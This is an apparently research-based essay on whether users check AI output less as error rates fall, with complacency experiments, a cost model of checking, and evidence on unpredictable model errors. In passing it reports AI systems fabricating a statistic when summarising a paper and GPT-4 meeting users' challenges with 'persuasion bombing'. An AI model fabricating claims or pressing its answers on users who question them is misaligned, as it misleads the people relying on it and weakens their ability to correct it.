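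Another benchmark for the bids is the tool's value. A success paid 50 cents, so one use of a tool that succeeds 90% of the time is worth 45 cents to someone who cares only about the average payoff.

| Failures in ten diagrams | Risk-neutral value | Average bid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45¢ | 27¢ | 18¢ |
| 3 | 35¢ | 24¢ | 11¢ |
| 5 | 25¢ | 21¢ | 4¢ |

People bid less than the tool appeared to be worth at every error rate, and the gap was largest when the tool failed least. This looks like an overreaction to a single failure, though people also responded weakly to further failures. Between one failure and five, the tool's value fell by 20 cents, but the average bid fell by only 6 cents. This weak response could also slow the growth of trust as systems improve. Cutting the failure rate from 30% to 10% made the tool worth 10 cents more but raised bids by only 3 cents.

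Participants may also have bid low for other reasons. The demonstration used prompts attributed to someone else, but participants had to write their own for the paid tasks and may have expected to do it less well. Writing a prompt also takes effort, and some people dislike gambling even at good odds. Doubts about their own prompts can't explain the whole pattern, though. If participants had simply expected their prompts to work 60% as often as the ones they saw, they would have bid 27, 21 and 15 cents, a much steeper fall than the actual one. No group saw ten successes, so the experiment can't show how much of the 18-cent gap came from seeing one failure and how much would have been there anyway.

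## The case that users stop checking when errors become rare

People can also trust a system too much, and improving the system may make this worse. After a long run of correct answers, a user expects few errors and turns to work that seems to need more attention. With less practice, the user gets worse at recognising errors, so the next one is more likely to go unnoticed. This can happen even to diligent users, because it is usually sensible to spend less effort on a check that rarely finds anything.

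This worry predates chatbots. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, about industrial plants and aircraft where machines did most of the work and people mostly watched. Bainbridge argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but then leave people to handle whatever the designers couldn't automate. Vigilance research had already found that even motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. Operators also lose skills they don't use, and they need those skills most when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training operators.

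### How rarity affects detection

The clearest evidence that rarity makes people miss things comes from an experiment without automation. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

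Some of those misses may have been slips. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff repeated the task in 2007 but let people correct their last response, and the effect almost disappeared. People who had pressed "no" dozens of times in a row apparently kept pressing it by habit. Wolfe's group later used harder pictures and found that people still missed rare targets more often, even when they could correct themselves.

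But fewer errors can escape even when people miss a larger share of them. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people missed 7% of tools when 50% of pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The share of all pictures with a missed tool therefore fell from 3.5% to 0.3%.

The same arithmetic limits how much harm complacency can do. If a system's error rate is p and users catch a share c of the errors, then p(1 − c) of its outputs contain an error that users miss. If the error rate then falls to q, at most q of the outputs can contain a missed error, even if users stop checking altogether. Users therefore miss fewer errors per output whenever the error rate falls by a larger proportion than c. Between o3 and GPT-5, for example, the share of answers with a major error fell by 78%. Someone who had been catching half of those errors could have stopped checking entirely and still missed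 fewer, but an editor who had been catching 95% of them would have missed more.

The claim that better systems lead to more escaped errors is therefore most plausible for careful professionals, who catch the most errors and so would miss the most if they checked less. Casual users never caught many errors, so a better system almost certainly means fewer escaped errors per answer for them.

### Attention and automated aids

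The reason people miss more errors when an aid usually works seems to depend on their other tasks. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

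After about 20 minutes, people whose automation stayed at the same level of reliability caught about 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose automation varied in reliability. When watching for failures was the only task, people did it very well, and the automation's reliability made no difference. So the people who missed failures were able to spot them but had moved their attention elsewhere. Chatbot users are often in a similar position. A writer checking quotations is usually also worrying about the argument, the length and the deadline.

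People can even do worse with an automated aid than without one. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator. All of them had instruments that were always right, and half also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those with only the instruments. When the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, students followed the aid about 65% of the time.

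These students had a perfect source in front of them and could check it at a glance, while someone checking a chatbot's claim about a court case has to find the case first. But the students had nothing personal at stake, unlike a lawyer about to file a brief.

There is less evidence that the skill of spotting errors fades. The best-known recent example comes from four centres in Poland, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths, and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. The doctors were also looking for growths rather than AI errors, but people who can no longer do a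 task well alone will presumably find it harder to notice when a machine does it badly.

### What happens when the AI gets better

Few experiments have varied the quality of people's AI and measured how hard they worked. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to screen 44 résumés each for a job that needed mathematical ability. The résumés described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so each had a correct answer. Recruiters had no AI, a weaker AI, a better one or a near-perfect one, and those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was. All the recruiters screened the first four résumés alone and the next eight with feedback, and the results come from the remaining 32.

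The figures below for the AI groups add Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI.

| Recruiters' AI | Accuracy of the AI | Recommendations followed | Time per résumé | Recruiters' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| Weaker | about 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| Better | about 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Near-perfect | over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

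Dell'Acqua concluded that recruiters with the better AI had fallen "asleep at the wheel". They followed it more often and spent about 11 seconds less on each résumé than recruiters with the weaker AI. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so it seems at least as accurate to say that the weaker AI made people work harder. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of a résumé, was about the same in every group.

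The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that gave more credit for being confidently right, and the group with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical controls). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this difference would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the result for time. He also notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several ways. For example, recruiters read that the better one had made "a few mistakes" and the weaker one "some mistakes", so the wording may have mattered as much as the accuracy figures.

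Collins's main objection is that recruiters with the better AI would have been right 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They were right only 74% of the time because they often overrode it, and many of those overrides were mistakes. Paying more attention might have helped them catch more of the AI's errors, but they would have done better overall by overriding it less.

The near-perfect AI is the closest match to a system that rarely errs, and recruiters who had it trusted it too little. They were told that it was right more than 99% of the time, but they still rejected about 15% of its recommendations, and virtually all of those rejections were wrong. They also spent nearly as long on each résumé as people working alone. However, complacency may not have had time to develop. Recruiters reviewed 40 résumés with AI at 19 seconds each, or about 13 minutes in total, and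 complacency in Parasuraman and colleagues' simulator appeared only after about 20 minutes.

### How many errors experts catch

Experts miss many errors even when they know the AI can be wrong. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each worked through six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice in every case, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three. The first group averaged 84.9% and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole effect came from the three flawed cases, the bad advice lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

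In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) measured detection more directly. EduPanel is an AI system that scores teaching videos for qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own, rating ten qualities per video. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Dong and colleagues had altered 34 of the 120 scores by at least two points, and analysed the 26 that were clear enough errors.

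The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they gave the altered score an agreement rating of 1 or 2. They also rejected 10% of the correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, from 29% of those two points off to 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. They caught undeserved praise (51%) more often than undeserved criticism (40%).

The experts had unusually good conditions for catching errors. They had already formed their own opinions, knew that the AI could be wrong, and could check every planted error against the video. Most chatbot users read the answer before forming their own, and often have nothing in front of them to check it against.

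The experts seldom changed their own scores after seeing the AI's. They did so in 17% of ratings when the AI's score was right and 21% when it was wrong. Keeping their original judgement protected them from the AI's errors. Someone editing a chatbot's draft starts from the AI's text, so any error stays in unless they fix it.

At these detection rates, rare errors would be very hard to detect without many false alarms. Suppose the experts reviewed 1,000 outputs, of which 1% were wrong. They would catch four or five of the ten errors but also object to 99 correct outputs, so only about 4% of their objections would be justified. In the experiment, where errors were common, about 59% of their objections were justified. Someone whose suspicions are nearly always wrong will probably want stronger grounds before objecting.

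Signal detection theory, a standard way to separate someone's ability to tell two things apart from their willingness to say so, gives a sense of what this would cost. Suppose that the experts' suspicion of each output varies along a bell curve, and that the curve for wrong outputs has the same shape as the one for correct outputs but a higher average. The share of errors they catch is then

Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(f)),

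where f is the share of correct outputs they reject, d is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Catching 44% of errors while rejecting 10% of correct outputs gives d ≈ 1.13. If the experts became strict enough to reject only 1% of correct outputs, they would catch only about 12% of errors. They would miss twice as many as they caught before, without paying less attention or losing any skill.

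### Why fabrications are harder to notice than ordinary faults

A fabrication usually lacks the warning signs that come with many other faults, such as a gauge reading that makes no sense or a page that won't load. A language model produces invented and true statements in the same way, by writing text that is likely to follow from what came before, so its inventions tend to look like what a reader would expect.

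*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes how Claude, when asked to summarise a 2018 paper, replied that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a qualitative study of poetry workshops about environmental change. It didn't look at memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth remarks that a precise number like 27% "makes a sentence feel checked". He noticed the error only because he was one of the paper's two authors, and most readers would have had to open the paper to find it.

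Catching an error depends more on knowing the subject than on general expertise. One of the videos in Dong and colleagues' study placed DNA replication at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored it, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge. EduPanel flagged the mistake. The experts knew about teaching but not necessarily about biology, and people often ask chatbots about the subjects they know least.

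Good writing can also make up for bad information. Communication scientists at Radboud University compared fluent and curt chatbots, with and without false statements. People rated a fluent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. If fluency raises ratings, the fluent chatbot should have scored higher unless people noticed errors, so the tie suggests that the errors lowered its rating about as much as fluency raised it. But someone who relies on that overall impression would still have no reason to prefer the accurate chatbot.

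A friendly manner seems to have a similar effect. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that people agreed with a chatbot's incorrect answers more often when it was warm. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

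A user who becomes suspicious may ask the chatbot whether it is sure. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied how consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to validate GPT-4's work on a business problem. When consultants checked its facts, pointed out inconsistencies or disagreed, the model often responded with more persuasion, which the researchers called "persuasion bombing". It might apologise and then defend the same conclusion with extra data and a longer argument, giving the consultant more to check. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and newer models may respond differently, but a system's defence of its own answer is never independent evidence for it. Asking other AI systems may work better, since Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate.

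People can also believe they have checked when they haven't. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they tended to remember seeing cues that they would have expected but that had not been there. This is another reason to think that fewer people check AI output than said they did when Kelley and colleagues asked.

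### Which experiments varied the error rate

To show that rarity makes people miss errors, an experiment has to change how often errors occur. Most of these experiments did something else.

| Experiment | How often errors or targets occurred | What the researchers varied |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | targets in 50%, 10% or 1% of pictures | how rare targets were |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | a high or low share of malfunctions missed by the automation | how reliable the automation was, and whether this changed over time |
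| Dell’Acqua | about 25%, 15% or under 1% of recommendations | how accurate the AI was |
| Skitka and colleagues (1999) | a minority of events | whether people had an aid |
| Qazi and colleagues | half of the cases, or none | whether the advice contained errors |
| Dong and colleagues | 28% of scores altered | nothing about the error rate |

Only Wolfe and colleagues isolated rarity and showed a clear effect on detection, and their volunteers worked without AI. Parasuraman and colleagues' main result is about automation whose reliability stays constant. Their constant-reliability groups included people whose automation was often wrong, so the result suggests that a steadily mediocre system can also make people complacent. Dell'Acqua varied the AI's accuracy but found a clear effect only on the time recruiters spent and how often they followed the AI. The experiments by Qazi, Dong and their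 colleagues show that trained people miss many errors when errors are common, but can't show whether those people would have missed a larger share if errors had been rare.

A direct test would have people do the same AI-assisted work at error rates of, say, 10% and 1%, long enough for habits to form. But collecting 100 errors at a 1% rate takes 10,000 outputs, which may be why researchers prefer to plant errors at higher rates.

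The explanation also assumes that people adjust their checking to the error rate, and some may not. Yazan and colleagues found that some people always checked the chatbot's answers and others never did. People who never check can't check less when errors become rarer. Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents had stopped checking with experience, so the explanation probably holds for some users, but nobody has measured how many.

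Not every missed error comes from too much trust. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can misdescribe why people make mistakes with computer support, and so lead to remedies that don't work. A reader who examines an invented quotation closely and finds nothing odd has not obviously relied too much on the chatbot. Telling that reader to be more careful would do little good, but a link to the original interview might help them catch the error.

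### What keeps people checking

People in Parasuraman and colleagues' simulator stayed alert when reliability varied, but deliberately making a chatbot worse would be perverse. It would be safer to plant harmless errors and tell people when they miss one. Airports do this by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, so that screeners see targets more often. A publisher could add a few fake quotations to a manuscript before a fact-check, as long as someone kept a list and removed them all afterwards.

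Holding people accountable has had mixed results. In a student experiment published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, those who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on pilots, but pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. This comes from an after-the-fact analysis, so conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. Still, it suggests that an employer can't create a habit of checking just by announcing that people are responsible for their AI's mistakes.

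The evidence conflicts on whether training helps. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, practice doesn't overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Yet in another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training focused on automation bias reduced errors of commission, though not errors of omission. Accepting a fabrication is an error of commission, so this kind of training could help chatbot users. General training in how to use AI may be less useful, since Qazi and colleagues' physicians had 20 hours of it and still did worse when the advice was wrong.

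In that experiment, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automation had not flagged, and as likely to follow the automation when other information contradicted it. Each crew member sees the same reassuring display and may assume that the other is checking. The five editorial rounds on Rosenbaum's book could have failed for the same reason, if each reader assumed that somebody had already compared the quotations with their sources.

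## The case that caution is a sound response to rare errors

A user who correctly believes that a chatbot is right 99% of the time can still have good reason to check its work. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error would do and how long the error would take to find, and a lower error rate changes neither. A judge will be just as angry about an invented case whether the chatbot invents one case in ten or one in a thousand.

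Courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that AI fabricated. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), lawyers now check AI-written briefs because the consequences of not checking are worse than the effort of checking. Some evidently still don't, but the reasoning is sound and can be made precise.

### When checking pays

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who gets a draft from an AI and decides how long to check it before handing it over. The model has five quantities:

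- q is the error rate, here the share of drafts that contain a defect, such as a wrong figure or a fabricated citation.
- V is the number of minutes the worker spends checking.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect, if there is one.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair a defect the worker finds.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped defect costs later, to the worker or anyone else. It is larger than R.

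The chance of finding a defect within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ).

This formula comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy. It assumes that a worker who hasn't found the defect yet is as likely to find it in the next minute as they were in the last. If κ is 5, the worker has a 63% chance of finding a defect in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15.

An extra minute of checking costs one minute. After V minutes, the chance that the draft has a defect the worker hasn't found is q·e^(−V/κ). The next minute will reveal it with a probability of about 1/κ, which saves c − R minutes. So the worker should continue as long as

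q·e^(−V/κ)·(c − R)/κ > 1.

At the start, when V is zero, this is true only if the error rate is above a threshold, which Lijo calls q†:

q† = κ/(c − R).

Below the threshold, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. Above it, the best checking time is

V* = κ ln(q/q†).

Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to deal with. The threshold is then 5/590, or about 0.85%. The last two columns below give the average time per draft spent on checking, repairs and escaped errors.

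| Drafts with a defect | Best checking time | Share of defects caught | Drafts with an escaped defect | Cost with best checking | Cost with no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 18.3 min | 60 min |
| 3% | 6.3 min | 72% | 0.85% | 11.6 min | 18 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 5.9 min | 6 min |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% | 3 min | 3 min |

A worker who checks each draft for the optimal length of time always stops when the remaining risk of an error falls to a threshold, q†. The same share of drafts therefore has an undetected error whether the AI's error rate is 10% or 1%. A better AI saves this worker time, but it doesn't make the finished work more accurate until the error rate falls below q†.

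This makes it harder to tell complacency from good judgement. The worker makes the best choice at both error rates, but catches 92% of defects when the rate is 10% and only 15% when it is 1%. That drop looks like the lapse of attention in the complacency experiments.

The table also shows that near the threshold, at a 1% error rate, the best amount of checking saves only about four seconds per draft compared with none. The case for caution about rare errors therefore depends on high stakes. If an escaped defect wasted 100 hours instead of ten, the threshold would be 0.08%, and a 1% error rate would justify 12.4 minutes of checking, about as much as a 10% rate justifies in the ten-hour case.

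Also, q is measured per draft, not per claim. An AI that gets 99% of its claims right can still put an error in about 18% of 20-claim drafts, which would justify about 15 minutes of checking in Lijo's example.

Making errors easier to find shortens checking and lets fewer defects through. Accurate citations, for example, might cut κ from 5 minutes to 2.5. At a 10% error rate, the best checking time would then fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9, and the share of drafts with an escaped defect would halve.

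### Trusting too much and too little

A user who is wrong about the error rate will check for too long or not long enough. If the true rate is 10% but the user thinks it is 1%, they check for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3, and 8.5% of their drafts have an escaped defect instead of 0.85%. They save about 12 minutes per draft on checking and repairs but lose about 46 minutes to the extra escaped defects, a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

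In general, a user who believes the error rate is q/m loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft, provided that both this user and one who knew the true rate would do some checking. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten (m = 0.1) costs only 7 minutes. So Lijo advises anyone who must be wrong about a model to "be wrong in the paranoid direction".

That advice doesn't hold for every error rate. The 33.5-minute loss occurs only when the true error rate is more than ten times the threshold, or 8.5% in this example. At a true rate of 1%, the paranoid user does worse. Someone who believes the rate is 10% checks for 12.3 minutes and loses 7 minutes, while someone who believes it is 0.1% doesn't check and loses about four seconds per draft.

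Tenfold overtrust would lose 33.5 minutes at a 1% error rate only if an escaped defect caused a loss of more than about 84 hours. An invented case in a court filing could easily cause a loss that large, as could a fabricated quotation in a published book. A wrong figure that a colleague notices the next morning almost certainly wouldn't.

### AI reviewers with a false error rate

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs, each with nine figures about three companies, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up the data behind each figure. Lijo told it to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs had an error.

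In the main test, 30% of 40 briefs had an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it looked up figures in every brief and no errors escaped. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the time values in the instructions, the reviewer saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

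Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, it corrected the brief. All the errors it missed were in figures it hadn't checked, and not checking was the right decision if only 3% of briefs had errors. A warning to treat the 3% error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, the reviewer noted that the rate was unverified and then checked nothing.

The experiment tested an AI reviewer, not people. The reviewer's instructions gave the costs, so it mostly had to do the arithmetic, whereas a person has to guess the costs and may get tired or bored. Even the AI didn't follow the formula closely. In a separate test with truthful error rates, it checked either all nine figures or none in 96% of reviews, although the formula predicts a gradual increase in checking.

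### Which assumptions matter

The exact results assume that a draft has at most one defect that matters, that repairing it doesn't introduce another, and that the chance of finding it follows the formula above. They also assume that the worker minimises the expected total cost, including costs to other people, and decides in advance how long to check rather than stopping at the first defect.

Lijo relaxed two of these assumptions. If the chance of finding a defect follows a different curve, the logarithmic rule for checking time fails and the share of drafts with a missed defect no longer stays constant. If the worker stops at the first defect, that share is 0.60% at an error rate of 30% and 0.84% at a rate of 2%, so slightly more flawed drafts get through when the AI is better. The most robust result, which holds for any detection curve, is that overtrust never makes the work slower or more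 accurate.

For fabrications, the most doubtful assumption is that a user who looks for long enough will find any error. None of the 12 teaching experts in Dong and colleagues' study initially spotted the mistake about DNA replication, and watching the video again might not have helped them. Suppose a user can recognise only half of all defects, however long they look. At a 10% error rate, their best strategy still leaves defects in 5.85% of drafts. At a 1% error rate, checking isn't worthwhile, so defects remain in 1% of drafts. For this user, a better AI does lead to more accurate work.

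This user might also do better to reject the AI's output. In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), readers can verify a text, trust it or ignore it. Once verifying takes too much effort, their best option is always either to trust the text or to ignore it.

Lijo's checking model starts after the worker has received a draft, but its time estimates can also help the worker decide whether to ask for one. At a 10% error rate, using the AI takes 18.3 minutes on average, plus the time to write the prompt and wait. Someone who could do the task reliably by hand in 15 minutes should do so, even if they know exactly how accurate the AI is. At a 1% error rate, using the AI takes only 5.9 minutes on average, plus prompting and waiting, so refusing to use it is harder to justify.

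The model also leaves out false alarms. A user who wrongly rejected 10% of correct drafts and spent ten minutes redoing each one would lose about a minute per draft, far more than the four seconds that checking saves in the example at a 1% error rate. On the other hand, Lijo assumes that workers care only about average losses. A lawyer who could lose their licence may reasonably check for longer than the average loss would justify.

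### How much evidence it takes to stop

To stop checking safely, a user needs to know that the error rate is below the threshold, and a short run of correct drafts can't establish this. If the true rate is q, the chance that k drafts in a row have no defects is (1 − q)^k. At the threshold, q† = 0.85%, this chance is 5% or less only if k is at least 352. The user would therefore have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects to be 95% confident that the rate is below the threshold. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean audits needed is 3/q†.

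Even an AI that is good enough will probably fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, there is a 17% chance that all 352 drafts will be clean. At 0.1%, the chance is 70%. A single defect means that the user needs a larger sample, but it doesn't show that checking is still necessary.

The audits also have to be thorough. With κ = 5, a 99% chance of finding a defect takes 23 minutes of checking, so 352 audits would take about 135 hours. Few people would do that for their own use, though an employer could divide the audits among everyone who does the same task. Someone who audited one draft every working day would need well over a year, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then.

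*From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes how this affects lawyers. The American Bar Association's Opinion 512 allows them to verify less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". But most lawyers have no measurements of how often their tool fails on a particular task, so they must either check everything or accept a risk of unknown size. Their own experience with the tool may not be a reliable guide either, because a model's performance can change while its name stays the same.

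A model's results on one task don't show how reliable it will be on another. In *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI for regulated firms, one model scored 92.7% across all the workflows tested but only 31.9% on reconciling financial statements. A firm that used the overall score to decide how much to check would have checked the reconciliations far too little.

Spot checks of a long document provide even less evidence, as *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) shows with a model of a reader who checks a random sample of claims. Suppose a manuscript has 400 claims, four of them false, and an editor checks 40 at random. The sample has a 65% chance of containing none of the false claims. If the editor initially thought four false claims and none were equally likely, finding no false claims in the sample should raise their confidence that the manuscript has none from 50% to only about 60%.

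### Errors that are hard to predict

Users could check much less if they knew where errors were likely to be. Suppose 1% of drafts have a defect, and all the defects are in one type of task that makes up a tenth of the work. A user who knows this can check those drafts for 12.3 minutes each and skip the rest. With the figures in Lijo's example, this user loses an average of 1.8 minutes per draft to checking and missed defects, compared with 5.9 for a user who can't tell the tasks apart. The user who knows where the defects are also misses only a tenth as many.

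Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, argues that average accuracy can make a system look safer than it is for its users. He compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but the long spans make up 80% of the distance, so the average that someone crossing experiences is 6.8 metres. A person who can tolerate an average of only 6 metres should stay off the bridge, although the simple average makes it look safe. If they could see the supports, they could use just the short spans.

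This is a good argument against relying on tests that give too little weight to the areas where a model knows least. It is weaker against OpenAI's test on typical ChatGPT prompts, because that test samples questions roughly in proportion to how often people ask them. But users still can't tell from an average which of their questions are risky, even if the average reflects real use.

People try to predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly from the answers they have already seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements, trained a model to predict them, and compared the predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight language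 models.

GPT-4 ranked first among the models tested at matching people's expectations for users who need to be only 50% sure of a right answer before relying on an AI, but last for users who need to be 99% sure. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can create false confidence, because people see a good answer and expect too much on other questions. The differences at the 99% level were small, though, with scores from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the best model. People saw only one answer before updating their beliefs, so the results describe first impressions better than long experience.

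A language model that can answer hard questions can still fail at easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks that included addition, anagrams and questions about geography and science. The models made more mistakes on questions that people expected to be harder, but there was seldom a range of easy questions that they reliably got right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty.

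Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge the models' answers. The number of wrong answers that people accepted as right was low only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are easy to check by comparing the letters, but checking a claim about geography takes outside knowledge.

None of those models used the reasoning methods that became common soon afterwards, but those methods didn't solve the problem at first. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that reasoning models still failed at simple counting and logic, and sometimes at famous puzzles that the researchers had made trivially easy.

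The best models now do much better, but their remaining errors are hard to predict. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 recent models 544 simple tasks, in groups of four near-identical versions. The top five models got 96–98% right on a single attempt, but they got all four versions right on all four attempts at each in only 80–92% of the groups. The researchers had chosen tasks that earlier models sometimes failed, so the error rate on ordinary simple tasks is presumably lower. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the results are weak evidence of how often models invent facts.

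A failure on one version did little to predict failures on the other three. Among the 12 best models, most groups with any failure had just one failed version. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single attempt and gave at least one right answer in four attempts on 97.9% of the tasks. It nearly always failed the same tasks again, so asking again wouldn't have helped much.

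How hard a task is for people was also a poor guide to how hard it is for models. Across 19 types of task, the ones that people found easier tended to be harder for the models, with a correlation of −0.64. Zhou and colleagues had found the opposite, but they compared easy and hard questions within the same type of task. A user might therefore be right to expect more mistakes in a long sum than in a short one, but wrong to expect more in logic than in counting objects in a picture.

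Systems that carry out multi-step tasks have a similar problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistance and customer service. Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more consistent when they repeated a task. The researchers argue that predictable failures are better than unpredictable ones, even if the unpredictable ones are rarer. In Lijo's model, this is true if predictability saves enough checking time to outweigh the losses from the extra failures.

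Errors that look random to users may still follow a pattern. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) used 18 scales to rate what questions demand from a model. It then used the ratings to predict whether 15 models would answer individual questions correctly, including questions from new tasks. Chatbot users don't have such ratings. If developers supplied them, users could check only the riskier questions, and general caution would be harder to defend.

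### Low stakes and other people's costs

Many uses of AI have low stakes, and under the same model their output isn't worth checking. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes, and an error takes 10 minutes to repair now or 15 minutes later. Catching the error early saves only 5 minutes, so the threshold is 5/5, or 100%, and checking never saves time overall. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's film recommendations as much as its legal citations is too cautious about the films.

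If a missed error loses the user an hour, checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 10%. OpenAI found a major error in 11.6% of gpt-5-main's answers to typical prompts, which would justify about 45 seconds of checking per answer. GPT-5 with reasoning had a rate of 4.8%, which would justify none. For tasks like these, the improvement in 2025 was large enough that users who kept checking were wasting time.

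The person who decides whether to check often doesn't bear the losses from errors, though. Suppose an employer loses ten hours to each missed error, while the worker who missed it loses only one. The worker's threshold for checking is 10%, but the threshold is 0.85% when everyone's time is counted. At an error rate of 10%, a worker who considers only their own time won't check at all, and the average draft will take up about 42 more minutes in total than it would with the best amount of checking.

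Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a more general model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. Unbiased workers can rationally delegate more and check less than their institution would want, even when the AI makes them more successful at the basic task. Small differences in how well workers can verify the AI's output can also lead to very different behaviour, including how much they check.

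## The case that total harm can grow while the error rate falls

Even if every user checked AI output sensibly, fabrications could do more total damage as the systems improved. An error rate measures how often errors occur per claim, answer or question. A court system or a scientific field has to deal with every error that reaches it, and the number of those errors also depends on how much people use AI and how many errors they catch.

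Total harm is the product of four quantities:

uses × error rate × share of errors that escape × cost per escaped error.

The error rate here is the share of uses that produce an error. In the invented example below, people use a system 1,000 times, it makes an error in 10% of uses, and one error in ten goes uncaught. A new system then lowers the error rate to 1%.

| | Uses | Error rate | Share escaping | Escaped errors |
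|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| New system, nothing else changes | 1,000 | 1% | 10% | 1 |
| New system, users check less | 1,000 | 1% | 50% | 5 |
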